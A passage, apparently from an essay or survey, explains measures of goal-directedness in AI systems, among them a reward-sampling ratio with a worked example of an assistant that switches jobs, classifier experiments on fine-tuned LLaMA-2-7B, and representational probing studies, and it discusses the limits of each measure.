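Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, replace the list of targets with a way of drawing goals at random. One version of their measure is

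G = (probability of the policy if we draw a reward function and then a near-optimal policy for it) / (probability of the policy if we draw policies directly).

The assistant that can switch to any of three jobs every hour has 3³ = 27 deterministic policies. If we draw a random value for each job, the optimal policy is always to go to the best job and stay there. "Always go to debugging" then has a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/27, so G = 9, while "never switch" has G = 0. If we instead draw a separate reward for each action in each job, and the assistant considers only the next hour, all 27 policies are equally likely and G = 1 for each. G therefore depends on how we draw the rewards, and that choice now plays the role that the outcome space did.

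Xu and Rivera also consider sparse rewards, which are close to zero except in a few states or transitions, because these should favor policies that look further ahead. In randomly generated environments, they trained a classifier to tell optimized policies from random ones. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which optimized policies did less often. They then fine-tuned versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B, grading one token, ten tokens or every token of a text. A classifier using the model's internal activations could tell these versions apart, even on a second set of math problems. The method therefore detects a difference in training, but a model graded on one token doesn't necessarily have longer-term goals than one graded on every token.

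More recent work also examines the model's internals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changes an agent's environment in controlled ways, gives it tasks with several goals, and probes its internal representations. MacDermott and colleagues had suggested that such evidence might reveal which variables a system is pursuing and remain more reliable when its environment changes. But finding that a model represents the position of the buttons wouldn't show that it has a preference about their position, since it also needs that information to get its preferred job. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher could alter the representation and see whether the assistant still ends up with the same job.
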